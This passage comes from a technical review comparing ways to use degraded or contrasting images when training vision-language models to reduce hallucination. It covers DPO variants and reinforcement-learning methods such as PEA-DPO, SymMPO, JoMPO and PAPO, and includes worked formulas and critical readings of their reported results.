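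The default is hard to copy exactly because the paper doesn't make clear what the percentage measures. "Randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image" could mean keeping a small window or cutting off a small strip. The paper describes the result as lacking visual information, which fits a small window better, but elsewhere it mentions images with parts erased. Later papers don't resolve this. *PEA-DPO* describes mDPO's rejected image as completely uninformative, which fits neither reading, and another paper calls it only a geometric transformation. The two readings produce very different images. A table with a strip missing may still show the revenue for 2019, but a window covering a tenth of the table probably won't.

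### Masking the part that matters most

A random crop may leave intact the part of the image that the answer depends on. *PEA-DPO*, from August 2026, instead picks the rejected image from 30 copies of each training image, each with a random mask over 9 per cent of the picture. CLIP, the model that scores how well images and texts match, turns the original and the copies into vectors, and the copy whose vector is least similar to the original's becomes the rejected image. Because all the masks are the same size, this copy should be the one that has lost the most important content.

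CLIP compares the pictures without using the question. If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the chosen mask will probably cover the dog. But in a table of company accounts, covering the cell with 48.3 hardly changes the picture's overall look, so the comparison gives no basis for choosing that mask over one that hides the heading.

The method also changes the loss. It drops the reference model and works with the average log-probability per token, which saves memory and prevents longer answers from counting for more. For the image comparison, the loss is

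$$\max\left(0,\;\gamma-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{|y_w|}\right),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is a target, set to 4.5. The idea is that a pair stops affecting the weights once it reaches the target. But an average difference of 4.5 means that a typical token must be about 90 times likelier with the clean image than with the masked one. Most words in a description, such as "the" or "image", barely depend on a tenth of the picture. As published, then, this part of the loss will almost never switch off, and it will keep pushing down the probability of the whole answer under the masked image. A low weight of 0.2 limits the effect.

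The researchers trained on 22,000 preference pairs labelled by a 34-billion-parameter model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 53.6 to 4.3 per cent on Object HalBench and from 36.4 to 10.3 per cent on AMBER, while the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02. But the model's descriptions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects actually present. The 13-billion-parameter version had the same Object HalBench rate and scored 3.16 on MMHal-Bench. These results are much better than mDPO's, but the data and the loss changed along with the rejected images. RLAIF-V, the method whose data they reused, had already reached 3.00 on MMHal-Bench and 16.0 per cent on Object HalBench without any rejected images.

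The ablation leaves it unclear how much the image comparison contributes. Training on one half of the loss gives an MMHal-Bench score of 2.81 and training on the other gives 2.44, but the table and the text disagree about which half is which. The table labels the rows with minus signs, which usually mark the part removed, while the text uses the same labels for the part kept. If the minus signs do mean removal, response pairs alone reach 2.81 and the masked images add about 0.2 points.

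The comparison of rejected images is more informative, because the researchers changed only the images:

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench (score) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging of 30 masks (9% of the picture) | 3.03 | 10.3 |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 12.3 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 11.3 |
| Random blocks masked (30% of the picture) | 2.64 | 14.1 |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 12.5 |

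Masking 9 per cent of the image, chosen with CLIP, works better than masking 30 per cent at random, so location seems to matter more than the amount masked. There is no comparison with a single random 9 per cent mask, which would show how much the CLIP selection adds. The ranking of the other degradations depends on the benchmark. Black images come second on MMHal-Bench but third on AMBER, where crops do better. Rotation probably does badly on MMHal-Bench because it removes almost nothing, so the rejected image still supports the answer.

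### The normalising terms no longer cancel

Image-contrast pairs also have a theoretical problem, which Liu and colleagues work out in detail. The term $\beta\log Z$ in the DPO reward cancels only when both sides of a pair share an image. With two images, subtracting the rewards gives

$$r(m_w,q,y_w)-r(m_l,q,y_w)=u+c,\qquad c=\beta\log Z(m_w,q)-\beta\log Z(m_l,q),$$

where $u$ is the margin that the image-contrast loss uses. The loss in mDPO simply leaves out $c$. That is correct only if the two normalising terms happen to be equal.

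Omitting $c$ changes the size of a single pair's gradient but not its direction. With $c$ included, the gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-(u+c))$ times the gradient of $u$. Without it, the factor is $-\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training, $u$ is 0, so the simplified loss gives every pair a factor of −0.5. The correct factor would be −0.12 if $c$ were 2, and −0.88 if $c$ were −2.

$Z$ is large when the reference model tends to give well-rewarded answers, so Liu and colleagues interpret $c$ as the difference in general answer quality between the two images. A clean image should usually get better answers, which makes $c$ positive. On that interpretation, the simplified loss pushes too hard, especially on pairs with severe degradation. Nobody can correct for this by measuring $c$, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to one image changes no preference between those answers,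 so comparisons between them can't determine $c$. The loss still rewards the behaviour that its designers want, but the derivation of DPO doesn't justify the weight that the loss gives each pair.

Their remedy, SymMPO, compares answers again rather than comparing images directly. For each image $m$, it finds a similar real image $m'$ and obtains good answers, $y$ and $y'$ respectively, to the same question about each. The model is trained to prefer $y$ to $y'$ when shown $m$, and $y'$ to $y$ when shown $m'$. Each comparison involves only one image, so the normalising terms cancel. For example, if the revenue for 2019 really is 43.8 in a second company's accounts, the model should prefer 48.3 with the first table and 43.8 with the second.

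This arrangement also solves the problem of unconditional preference. If the model ignores the images, its margin in favour of $y$ is $d$ in the first comparison and $-d$ in the second. Whatever $d$ is, the two losses add up to at least 1.386, their total at the start of training, so preferring one answer for its style or length can't reduce the total below that value.

SymMPO requires a second good answer for every pair, so it loses much of the simplicity of degrading an image. Liu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model caption the images and a large language model rewrite answers to match the captions. The method also fails when the second image is black, because there is no meaningful answer for a black image.

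### Spotting damage instead of reading content

A different objection is that the model may take a shortcut. It can satisfy the image-contrast loss on a shrunken table by detecting that the picture is blurred and lowering the probability of whatever answer follows, without reading the 48.3. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, argue that visibly corrupted images encourage this shortcut, and they propose JoMPO, a method that uses intact images on both sides.

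They searched about 17 million images for pairs that CLIP considers nearly identical but that DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, considers different. One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing left in one picture and right in the other. Neither picture is damaged, so the model being trained must look at the butterfly to tell them apart. For each of about 5,000 pairs, GPT-4o wrote a question and one answer for each picture.

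The loss includes the two opposite answer comparisons that SymMPO uses. For each answer, it also ranks the matching image first, no image second and the contradictory image last. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking the three conditions in that order. At the start, all three have the same score, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 and the ranking loss is 1.79.

Two studies have compared ordinary DPO, DPO with an added image contrast, and a symmetric method on the same base of training data. All the models are versions of LLaVA-1.5.

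| Study and model size | Benchmark | DPO | DPO with image contrast | Symmetric method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 7 billion | Object HalBench (%) | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| | MMHal-Bench (score) | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| Liu and colleagues, 13 billion | Object HalBench (%) | 15.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| | MMHal-Bench (score) | 2.65 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Kim and Yoon, 7 billion | Object HalBench (%) | 28.3 | 26.0 | 12.3 |
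| | MMHal-Bench (score) | 2.42 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Kim and Yoon, 13 billion | Object HalBench (%) | 36.0 | 30.3 | 13.0 |
| | MMHal-Bench (score) | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.88 |

The fall from 26.0 to 12.3 does not by itself establish the shortcut, because the rejected image was only one of several changes. The version with image contrast used cropped pictures and one good answer per pair. JoMPO replaced the crop with a contradictory picture, trained on both answers in both directions, and added the ranking with its no-image condition. When Kim and Yoon kept the simpler loss and varied only the rejected image, contradictory pictures gave an MMHal-Bench score of 2.44, crops 2.42, noised and black images 2.39 each, and random photographs 2.35. If damage detection were the main fault of cropped images, replacing them with contradictory pictures should have raised the score by more than 0.02 points.

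Most of the improvement must therefore come from the loss. Without the ranking, JoMPO's MMHal-Bench score falls from 2.77 to 2.61, and without the symmetry it falls to 2.55. With both removed, it is 2.36, about the same as ordinary DPO. These ablations don't include Object HalBench, where the gain was largest, so they don't show how much each component contributed there.

The shortcut remains plausible. To test for it, one could mask an empty corner of the table, leaving the revenue figure legible, and measure the probability of 48.3 before and after training. If training has made the answer much less likely under this mask, the model has learned to react to masks. Kim and Yoon don't report such a measurement.

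Liu and colleagues found that ordinary DPO hallucinated least on Object HalBench, which counts against both newer designs. They suggest that their captions were unreliable about fine details, which matters more for long descriptions than for yes-or-no questions. But ordinary DPO learned from the same captions, so this doesn't explain why adding image comparisons increased hallucination. SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind of second image except black ones, which supports the symmetric form. The normalising terms may not be the reason, though, since SymMPO also had an extra good answer to learn from.

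An earlier design avoids the shortcut in another way. Xie and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest strange replacements for objects and a diffusion model to paint them in. In their published example, a couple cuts a pile of rocks instead of a cake. The chosen answer is "a pile of rocks", so the edited picture is the preferred input and the original photograph is the rejected one. A model that always favoured unaltered pictures would get this pair wrong.

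### Removing a single object

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from the errors that a model actually makes. A detection program finds an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a kitchen, and masks it repeatedly until the program can no longer detect the object. The model then describes the edited picture ten times. If it mentions a sink in at least five of them, the picture goes into the training set, because the model is evidently inferring the sink from the kitchen around it.

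The main method builds response-contrast pairs from the edited picture. The model writes both answers, which are identical up to one sentence. In the chosen answer, that sentence describes only things the detector can find, and in the rejected one it mentions something that isn't there. Training scores both answers with the edited picture as input, so the mask is present on both sides and doesn't help the model tell them apart.

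Selecting pictures that mislead the model gave a hallucination rate of 4.0 per cent on Object HalBench, compared with 9.3 per cent when objects were removed at random. *LPOI* (2025) also targets particular objects, but it ranks a series of images interpolated between versions with and without the object, instead of comparing two.

Yang and colleagues tried their edited pictures as rejected inputs too, by adding image-contrast pairs to the data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that compares single sentences. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show what this gains and what it costs:

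| Training | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | VQA v2 (%) | TextVQA (%) | MM-Vet (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 31.0 |
| HII-DPO (two answers, one edited picture) | 4.0 | 13.5 | 77.8 | 58.2 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 78.4 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| SENTINEL with edited pictures as rejected inputs | 1.5 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 57.5 | 32.2 |

Using the pictures as rejected inputs more than halves SENTINEL's hallucination rates but lowers all three general scores, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the parts of the answer that are still true of the degraded image. If the answer is "A woman is cooking in a kitchen with a sink" and the mask hides only the sink, the image-contrast loss still lowers the probability of the woman, the cooking and the kitchen, which are plainly visible, so the model learns to say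 less. This explanation is convincing for long descriptions and also applies to PEA-DPO's 9 per cent masks, but not to cases where the whole answer is one number that the degradation has made illegible.

### When to use the degraded image as the rejected input

mDPO, PEA-DPO and JoMPO all add their image comparisons to ordinary DPO, so someone who already has response-contrast pairs only needs to decide whether to add the second kind. The extra cost is moderate. DPO scores two answers under the clean image, and an image-contrast term needs one more score, for the chosen answer under the degraded image.

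Response-contrast pairs are the better starting point when degradation produces believable misreadings, as it does with tables. They show the model which wrong answer to avoid, and the theory behind DPO covers them. An image-contrast pair with the same table makes the correct value, 48.3, less likely when the digits are illegible, but it doesn't directly make the misreading, 43.8, less likely.

Image-contrast pairs are useful when the model gives the same answer with and without the evidence. If LLaVA mentions a sink both for the full kitchen and for the picture with the sink masked, a response-contrast pair contains no difference to learn from. An image-contrast pair can still teach the model that mentioning the sink should depend on the picture. However, the degradation must remove the evidence. If the digits in a shrunken table are faint but legible, the image-contrast loss would penalise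 the model for correctly reading 48.3.

To find out whether the addition is needed, practitioners can repeat the no-image test on their own data by training one model with the images and one without them. If the two perform about equally well, they are mostly learning habits of wording from the response pairs, and an image comparison or a symmetric loss is worth trying.

Long descriptions need more care because most of a description usually remains true of the degraded image. HII-DPO avoids penalising the true parts by comparing two sentences given the same edited picture. Text-heavy tasks need a separate check. When Yang and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5-7B model trained with mDPO, it scored 47.3 per cent on TextVQA, about 11 points below the model without that training. A drop that large would be serious for anyone training on tables, though image comparisons don't always cause one. SENTINEL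 with edited pictures lost less than a point, and JoMPO gained 1.3.

These studies also leave label-free training largely untested, because people, stronger models or a detection program had written or checked the chosen answers. If the model misreads the clean table as 46.3 and nobody notices, both the image-contrast loss and the anchor will make the model more likely to answer 46.3 when shown that table. The closest test with unchecked answers is the extra loss term in P²-DPO, which seemed to reduce hallucination, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

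## Comparison with training on correctness alone

People who have an answer key can train a vision-language model without degrading images. The model answers questions about clean images, and training reinforces the answers that match the key. Degraded images are therefore worth using if there is no key, or if the model learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from having its answers marked right or wrong.

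### What each signal can teach

The training methods differ in whether they consult a correct answer and whether they use a degraded image:

| | Clean images only | Clean and degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer consulted | DPO that prefers a larger model's answers to a smaller model's | Label-free pairs |
| Correct answer consulted | Fine-tuning on right answers; DPO on right against wrong answers; reinforcement learning that rewards right answers | Label-based pairs; reinforcement learning with an added comparison of clean and degraded images |

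In the table of company accounts, fine-tuning on correct answers makes the right answer, 48.3, more likely and every other answer less likely, without specifically targeting the misreading, 43.8. It also keeps every right answer in the training data, including those the model could have given without looking at the image.

DPO on right and wrong answers to the same clean image singles out the misreading only if the model produces it. If the model writes 43.8 once in 50 attempts, there is an 85 per cent chance that a sample of eight answers won't contain it. The model makes this misreading more often on the shrunken table, so one attempt may be enough. However, an error sampled from a shrunken copy may be one that the model doesn't make on clean images, a risk that sampling from the clean image avoids.

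Reinforcement learning also needs a mixture of right and wrong answers. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an answer is its advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model ignores the image and guesses eight times at a question with four options, getting two answers right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so if a lucky answer misreads a figure, training reinforces the misreading too.

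Label-based pairs avoid some of this undeserved credit. When the wording of a question reveals the answer, the model will usually be right from the degraded image too, and the filter drops the pair. Guesses are harder to exclude, because a model that guesses among four options will be right from the clean image and wrong from the degraded one about 19 per cent of the time, and those pairs all pass the filter. Still, two guesses from the same clean image would produce a right-and-wrong pair twice as often. For open questions with numerical answers, lucky guesses are rare under either method.

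If the model never answers a question correctly, no method that uses an answer key can learn from that question, except perhaps through the added image comparison. Methods that use label-free pairs still can, because one wrong answer may contain fewer misreadings than another.

### Fine-tuning on right answers

Huang and colleagues compared training on their preference pairs with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. To collect those answers, they had the model answer questions using clean images and kept the correct responses, including the reasoning. The training sets were again HiTab, VQA v2 and GQA. The table shows three of the five benchmarks for the larger model.

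| Training set | Method | HiTab (%) | WikiTQ (%) | GQA (%) | Average of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 67.93 | 66.40 | 39.95 | 58.1 |
| HiTab | Fine-tuning | 69.89 | 65.90 | 39.05 | 58.3 |
| | Label-free pairs | 71.91 | 67.15 | 42.05 | 60.4 |
| | Label-based pairs | 71.40 | 69.90 | 42.90 | 61.4 |
| VQA v2 | Fine-tuning | 65.40 | 62.85 | 42.10 | 56.8 |
| | Label-free pairs | 68.81 | 65.40 | 44.60 | 59.6 |
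| | Label-based pairs | 70.58 | 68.15 | 44.75 | 61.2 |
| GQA | Fine-tuning | 64.27 | 66.05 | 43.05 | 57.8 |
| | Label-free pairs | 70.20 | 68.20 | 43.35 | 60.6 |
| | Label-based pairs | 69.19 | 69.60 | 47.50 | 62.1 |

Fine-tuning works reasonably well on the kind of question used in training. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 raised accuracy on that benchmark by 5.20 points, slightly more than label-free pairs did (4.80), but lowered accuracy by 6.51 points on MathVision, 3.55 on WikiTQ and 2.53 on HiTab. Label-free pairs raised accuracy on MathVision by 0.79 points but lowered it on WikiTQ by 1.00. Label-based pairs raised accuracy on both, by 0.49 points on MathVision and 1.75 on WikiTQ.

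The drop on MathVision was probably not a fluke of one training run. All three fine-tuned models scored 5 to 8 points below the untrained model on a version of the benchmark with shrunken images. This version is a rough repeat of the test, because shrinking the images hardly affects the untrained model's score.

DPO may do less damage because its loss discourages the model from moving far from the reference model, whereas the loss in ordinary fine-tuning does not. The fine-tuned model may also have learned habits that suit photographs, such as reasoning briefly, and applied them to mathematics. Both explanations are guesses. Huang and colleagues don't give a learning rate for either method, and a lower one might have reduced the damage from fine-tuning.

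Huang and colleagues also conclude that label-free pairs give most of the benefit of label-based ones. On the three benchmarks in the table, the share is between 50 and 70 per cent. The label-based gains also came from much less data, since only 2,841 of HiTab's 7,417 training questions passed the filter. Label-based pairs are therefore the better choice when an answer key is already available.

It is more surprising that label-free pairs beat fine-tuning, which uses the answer key. However, the degraded image is not the only difference between the two methods, because fine-tuning has no rejected answers. Zhu (2025), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, argues that preference training is valuable for vision-language models because of what they learn from the rejected answers, and that fine-tuning can match it by including this negative signal. The advantage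 of label-free pairs over fine-tuning might then have nothing to do with how the rejected answers were made.

### Right and wrong answers to the same image

An experiment in the appendix to *VisualDeltas* comes closer to isolating the effect of the degraded image. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each clean image and used DPO to train the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. The other training settings matched those for label-based pairs, so the main difference is whether the wrong answer comes from the clean image or the shrunken one. They published the total gain over all benchmarks, in points:

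| Model | Training set | Wrong answers from shrunken images | Wrong answers from clean images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | HiTab | 10.23 | 10.21 | 0.02 |
| | VQA v2 | 10.39 | 8.34 | 2.05 |
| | GQA | 12.84 | 9.12 | 3.72 |
| 3 billion | HiTab | 10.10 | 9.42 | 0.68 |
| | VQA v2 | 9.85 | 8.50 | 1.35 |
| | GQA | 10.95 | 8.91 | 2.04 |

Huang and colleagues compare 10.23 with 8.34 to support their claim that the degraded image adds something, but those figures come from different training sets. The correct comparison for HiTab is 10.23 with 10.21, which is a tie.

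The totals also disagree with the individual benchmark results. With label-based pairs on HiTab, the larger model's gains on the five benchmarks were 3.47, 3.50, 3.55, 2.95 and 0.26 points, which add up to 13.73. The published total is 10.23, which is the sum without the 3.50 for WikiTQ. For the smaller model, the gain on WikiTQ alone exceeds the published total in all six cases. The totals most likely leave out WikiTQ and cover only the other four benchmarks.

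If so, the largest difference in the table, 3.72, amounts to less than a point per benchmark. Huang and colleagues give no error bars, but the effect of chance can be roughly estimated. If two trained models differ in whether they are right on 15 per cent of the questions, and each benchmark has about 2,000 questions, the difference between their totals could be off by about 3.5 points either way, before counting any variation between training runs. All six differences favour the shrunken images, which is some evidence for a real effect, but the six comparisons share the same test questions and one of the differences is practically zero.

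The number of pairs may also differ. Huang and colleagues don't report how many pairs the clean-image version used or how many answers they sampled for each question. Having fewer pairs could account for a gap of this size, while having more could mean that the advantage of the shrunken images is larger than the gap shows.

The totals omit one benchmark, WikiTQ, but all four methods can be compared on it for the smaller model. The untrained model scored 38.45 per cent.

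| Training set | Fine-tuning on right answers (%) | DPO, wrong answers from clean images (%) | Label-based pairs (%) | Label-free pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 45.75 | 50.05 | 51.35 | 52.15 |
| VQA v2 | 48.30 | 50.60 | 52.45 | 51.45 |
| GQA | 48.15 | 48.90 | 50.60 | 51.70 |

Label-based pairs scored 1.3 to 1.9 points higher than the clean-image version with every training set, but most of the improvement came without degraded images. With HiTab, for example, DPO on clean images alone gained 11.6 points, compared with 12.9 for label-based pairs. Even fine-tuning gained 7 to 10 points. This fits the suspicion that the smaller model mainly had to learn to format its answers as required. The differences between the last two columns are too small to interpret, since the label-free model trained on VQA v2 scores 51.45 here and 52.20 in the study's comparison of degradation strengths.

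Label-free pairs also perform well on the larger model. Without WikiTQ, their gains total 9.02 points with HiTab, 11.12 with VQA v2 and 9.93 with GQA. If the published totals all leave out WikiTQ, the clean-image version gained 10.21, 8.34 and 9.12 on the same benchmarks. Training without an answer key therefore did about as well as training on verified right and wrong answers, with only two answers per question. This result is a stronger argument for degraded images than their small advantage when an answer key is available.

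### Pairs from larger models

Another way to do without an answer key is to assume that a larger model's answers are better than a smaller one's, as Geng and colleagues did with text. Huang and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of pairs. In the first, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 7-billion-parameter model. In the second, the preferred answers came from the 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 3-billion-parameter version.

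On HiTab, training on pairs built from the 32-billion-parameter model's answers gave an accuracy of 67.55 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 67.93 and well below the 71.91 achieved with label-free pairs. On WikiTQ, however, the larger model's pairs raised accuracy by 4.15 points. Huang and colleagues describe this as comparable to the 3.50 points from label-based pairs, but only the label-based pairs require an answer key. Label-free pairs, which are the like-for-like comparison, raised accuracy by 0.75 points, so the larger model was clearly the better source on WikiTQ.

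Both sets of pairs lowered accuracy on MathVision, by 2.99 points for the set with the 32-billion-parameter model's answers and 2.21 for the other. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a shift in the data distribution, meaning that the outside model writes differently from the model being trained. That can't fully explain the smaller loss, because the chosen answers in that set came from the model being trained. In both sets, the chosen and rejected answers came from different models and may have differed in style as well as accuracy. Answers from a single model to a clean and a shrunken image should differ less in style, although they still differ in length.

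The pairs that use the 7-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and the 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected are a useful comparison for the label-free pairs, because both sets take their chosen answers from the same model, given the same clean images. Training on them raised the WikiTQ score by 0.85 points, about as much as training on label-free pairs. The smaller model is 9 points less accurate on HiTab than the larger one, while shrinking the images lowers the larger model's accuracy by 34 points. We therefore can't tell whether shrunken images produce more useful errors in general or just a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers on tables.

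### Adding a degraded image to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards can greatly raise a model's scores without making it rely on its images, as Gao and colleagues found when they removed the images.

Wang and colleagues, who had traced two thirds of a GRPO-trained model's errors to perception, responded with a method called perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO). It keeps the correctness reward and adds a comparison between the clean image and a copy in which a random 60 per cent of the patches are masked. Training maximises

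$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\mathrm{mask}})\right]-\eta_1 H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}].$$

- $\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$ is the usual objective, which makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
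- $o$ is an answer that the model wrote from the clean image $I$, $q$ is the question and $I_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the masked copy.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much masking the image changes the model's probabilities. It is 0 if masking changes nothing.
- $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens.
- $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights.

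Suppose two answers are both correct, but one is equally likely with the clean and masked images, while the other is ten times more likely with the clean image. GRPO rewards them equally. The added term is zero for the first answer, which doesn't depend on the image, and positive for the second. However, the term doesn't measure correctness. A misreading such as 43.8 may also depend strongly on the image, and only the correctness reward discourages it.

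The term resembles an image-contrast pair. However, the gradient of the DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows, while the divergence has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing the divergence long after the comparison has stopped improving the answers.

Two formulas in the PAPO paper appear to be inverted, so the published code is also worth checking before implementing the method. Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence as $r-\log r-1$, where $r$ is the probability of the answer with the clean image divided by its probability with the masked one. For answers sampled with the clean image, the standard estimator uses the inverse of that ratio. When an answer is ten times as likely with the clean image, the printed formula gives 6.7 and the standard one 1.4, so the printed formula would reward extreme differences much more. The entropy formula also lacks a minus sign.

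### What PAPO achieved and how it fails

Wang and colleagues trained each model on the same 39,000 or so questions with and without their addition. They did this with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, with the most visual part of one counted again separately.

| Model | Method | Correctness reward only (%) | With PAPO (%) | Gain (points) |
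|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 2.88 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 | 8.15 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as relative improvements of 4.4 to 17.5 per cent. The 17.5 per cent corresponds to the 8.15-point gain in the last row, where training with DAPO alone collapsed in its later stages and finished below plain GRPO. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse. The other rows suggest a typical gain of 2 to 3 points.

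For the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, about 60 per cent of the total gain came from one benchmark, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.94 to 89.81 per cent. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points, although the score on We-Math, a mathematics benchmark, fell by 1.33 points. Counting depends heavily on the image, so the large gain there fits the method's purpose, as does a 30.5 per cent fall in perception errors. Gains are likely to be smaller on tasks that resemble the other benchmarks.

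Wang and colleagues also tried NoisyRollout, which adds answers generated from moderately altered images to the group that GRPO compares. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 47.92 to 50.61 per cent, more than PAPO did, although four of the nine scores fell. Combining NoisyRollout with PAPO raised the average to 51.89 per cent. Degraded images can therefore help reinforcement learning by varying the answers, without an extra term in the objective.

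The main danger with PAPO is that training collapses. With $\gamma=0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.38 per cent, compared with 47.92 without PAPO, and the entropy terms didn't prevent this. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even at $\gamma=0.02$ unless Wang and colleagues added regularisation. A collapsed model inserts unrelated words into its reasoning. Warning signs during training include rises in both entropies and in the share of token updates that hit GRPO's size limit.

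The objective includes entropy terms to prevent this. With both terms, the larger model reached its average of 61.66 per cent. The average was 61.12 when Wang and colleagues restrained only the entropy under the clean image, and 60.42 when they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Restraining only the entropy under the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

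Replacing the masked image with a completely black one also makes training collapse sooner. On the smaller model, with $\gamma=0.01$, the black image gave an average of 48.51 per cent, against 49.26 per cent with 60 per cent of the patches masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a black image encourages the model to attend to the picture regardless of what it contains. Kim and Yoon raised a similar objection to damaged images in DPO.

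### A second comparison for harmless noise

*Thinking with Deltas* builds on the same idea. Gao and colleagues argue that an answer should change when the image loses the evidence, but stay the same when the evidence is still there. They therefore use a masked copy and a noised copy, and treat them in opposite ways:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{nec}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{clean}}\|\pi^{\mathrm{mask}})-\lambda_{\mathrm{rob}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{clean}}\|\pi^{\mathrm{noise}})-\lambda_{\mathrm{ent}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi^{\mathrm{noise}})+H(\pi^{\mathrm{mask}})\right]$$

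The three $\pi$ terms are the model's probabilities given the clean, masked and noised images, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The mask term rewards probabilities that differ greatly from those for the clean image, and the noise term penalises them. For example, the probability of 48.3 should fall if the mask hides the revenue for 2019, but stay the same if light noise leaves the digits legible. Without the entropy penalty, the model could avoid the noise penalty by spreading its probability evenly over all tokens whatever the image shows.

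Whether a degradation counts as harmless depends on the subject. For mathematics, Gao and colleagues masked 60 per cent of each image and used 500 steps of diffusion noise. For medical images they reduced this to 20 per cent and 100 steps, to preserve small signs of disease. They trained separate models for the two subjects, and the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL were as follows:

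| Training | Mathematics, six benchmarks (%) | Medicine, four benchmarks (%) | All ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| GRPO with the mask term | 64.0 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| GRPO with the noise term | 63.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| GRPO with both terms | 65.2 | 76.4 | 69.7 |

Overall, the two terms' separate gains of 2.7 and 1.6 points add up to the 4.3 points gained with both, so their effects are additive and don't reinforce each other as Gao and colleagues say. The additional gain is still a good reason to use both. The mask term contributes more, and on its own it is nearly the same method as PAPO.

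Most of the mathematics scores that Gao and colleagues report for GRPO, DAPO and PAPO were probably copied from the PAPO paper, although they state that they reproduced all the baselines in the same environment. Of these 36 scores, 33 agree with the PAPO paper to within a tenth of a point, and separate training runs would hardly ever match so closely. The other three are all lower than in the PAPO paper. Differences in hardware, software or settings could therefore account for some of the gap between GRPO and any of the last three rows of the table, so the gaps among those three rows are easier to trust.

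The improvement over GRPO also varies with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 per cent on the ten benchmarks, 4.1 points more than with GRPO. NoisyRollout, which uses altered images more simply, reached 61.4 per cent, so the full method, with its two extra terms, offers little more at this size.

### When reinforcement learning is the better choice

Neither PAPO nor *Thinking with Deltas* includes DPO in its main comparisons, so the choice between them and DPO depends on the task and the available compute. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also must generate a new group of answers for every question throughout training, and the added terms require the model to score those answers again under one or two degraded images. DPO can generate all its pairs before training starts.

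The extra work is easiest to justify when the model's errors include both misreading and faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues' pairs improved results on table and photograph questions but raised MathVision by less than a point, whereas GRPO alone added 19 points on the mathematical benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning uses answers from the current model, so training can also adapt as the model's errors change. Preference pairs made in advance reflect the starting model's errors, some of which may disappear early in training.

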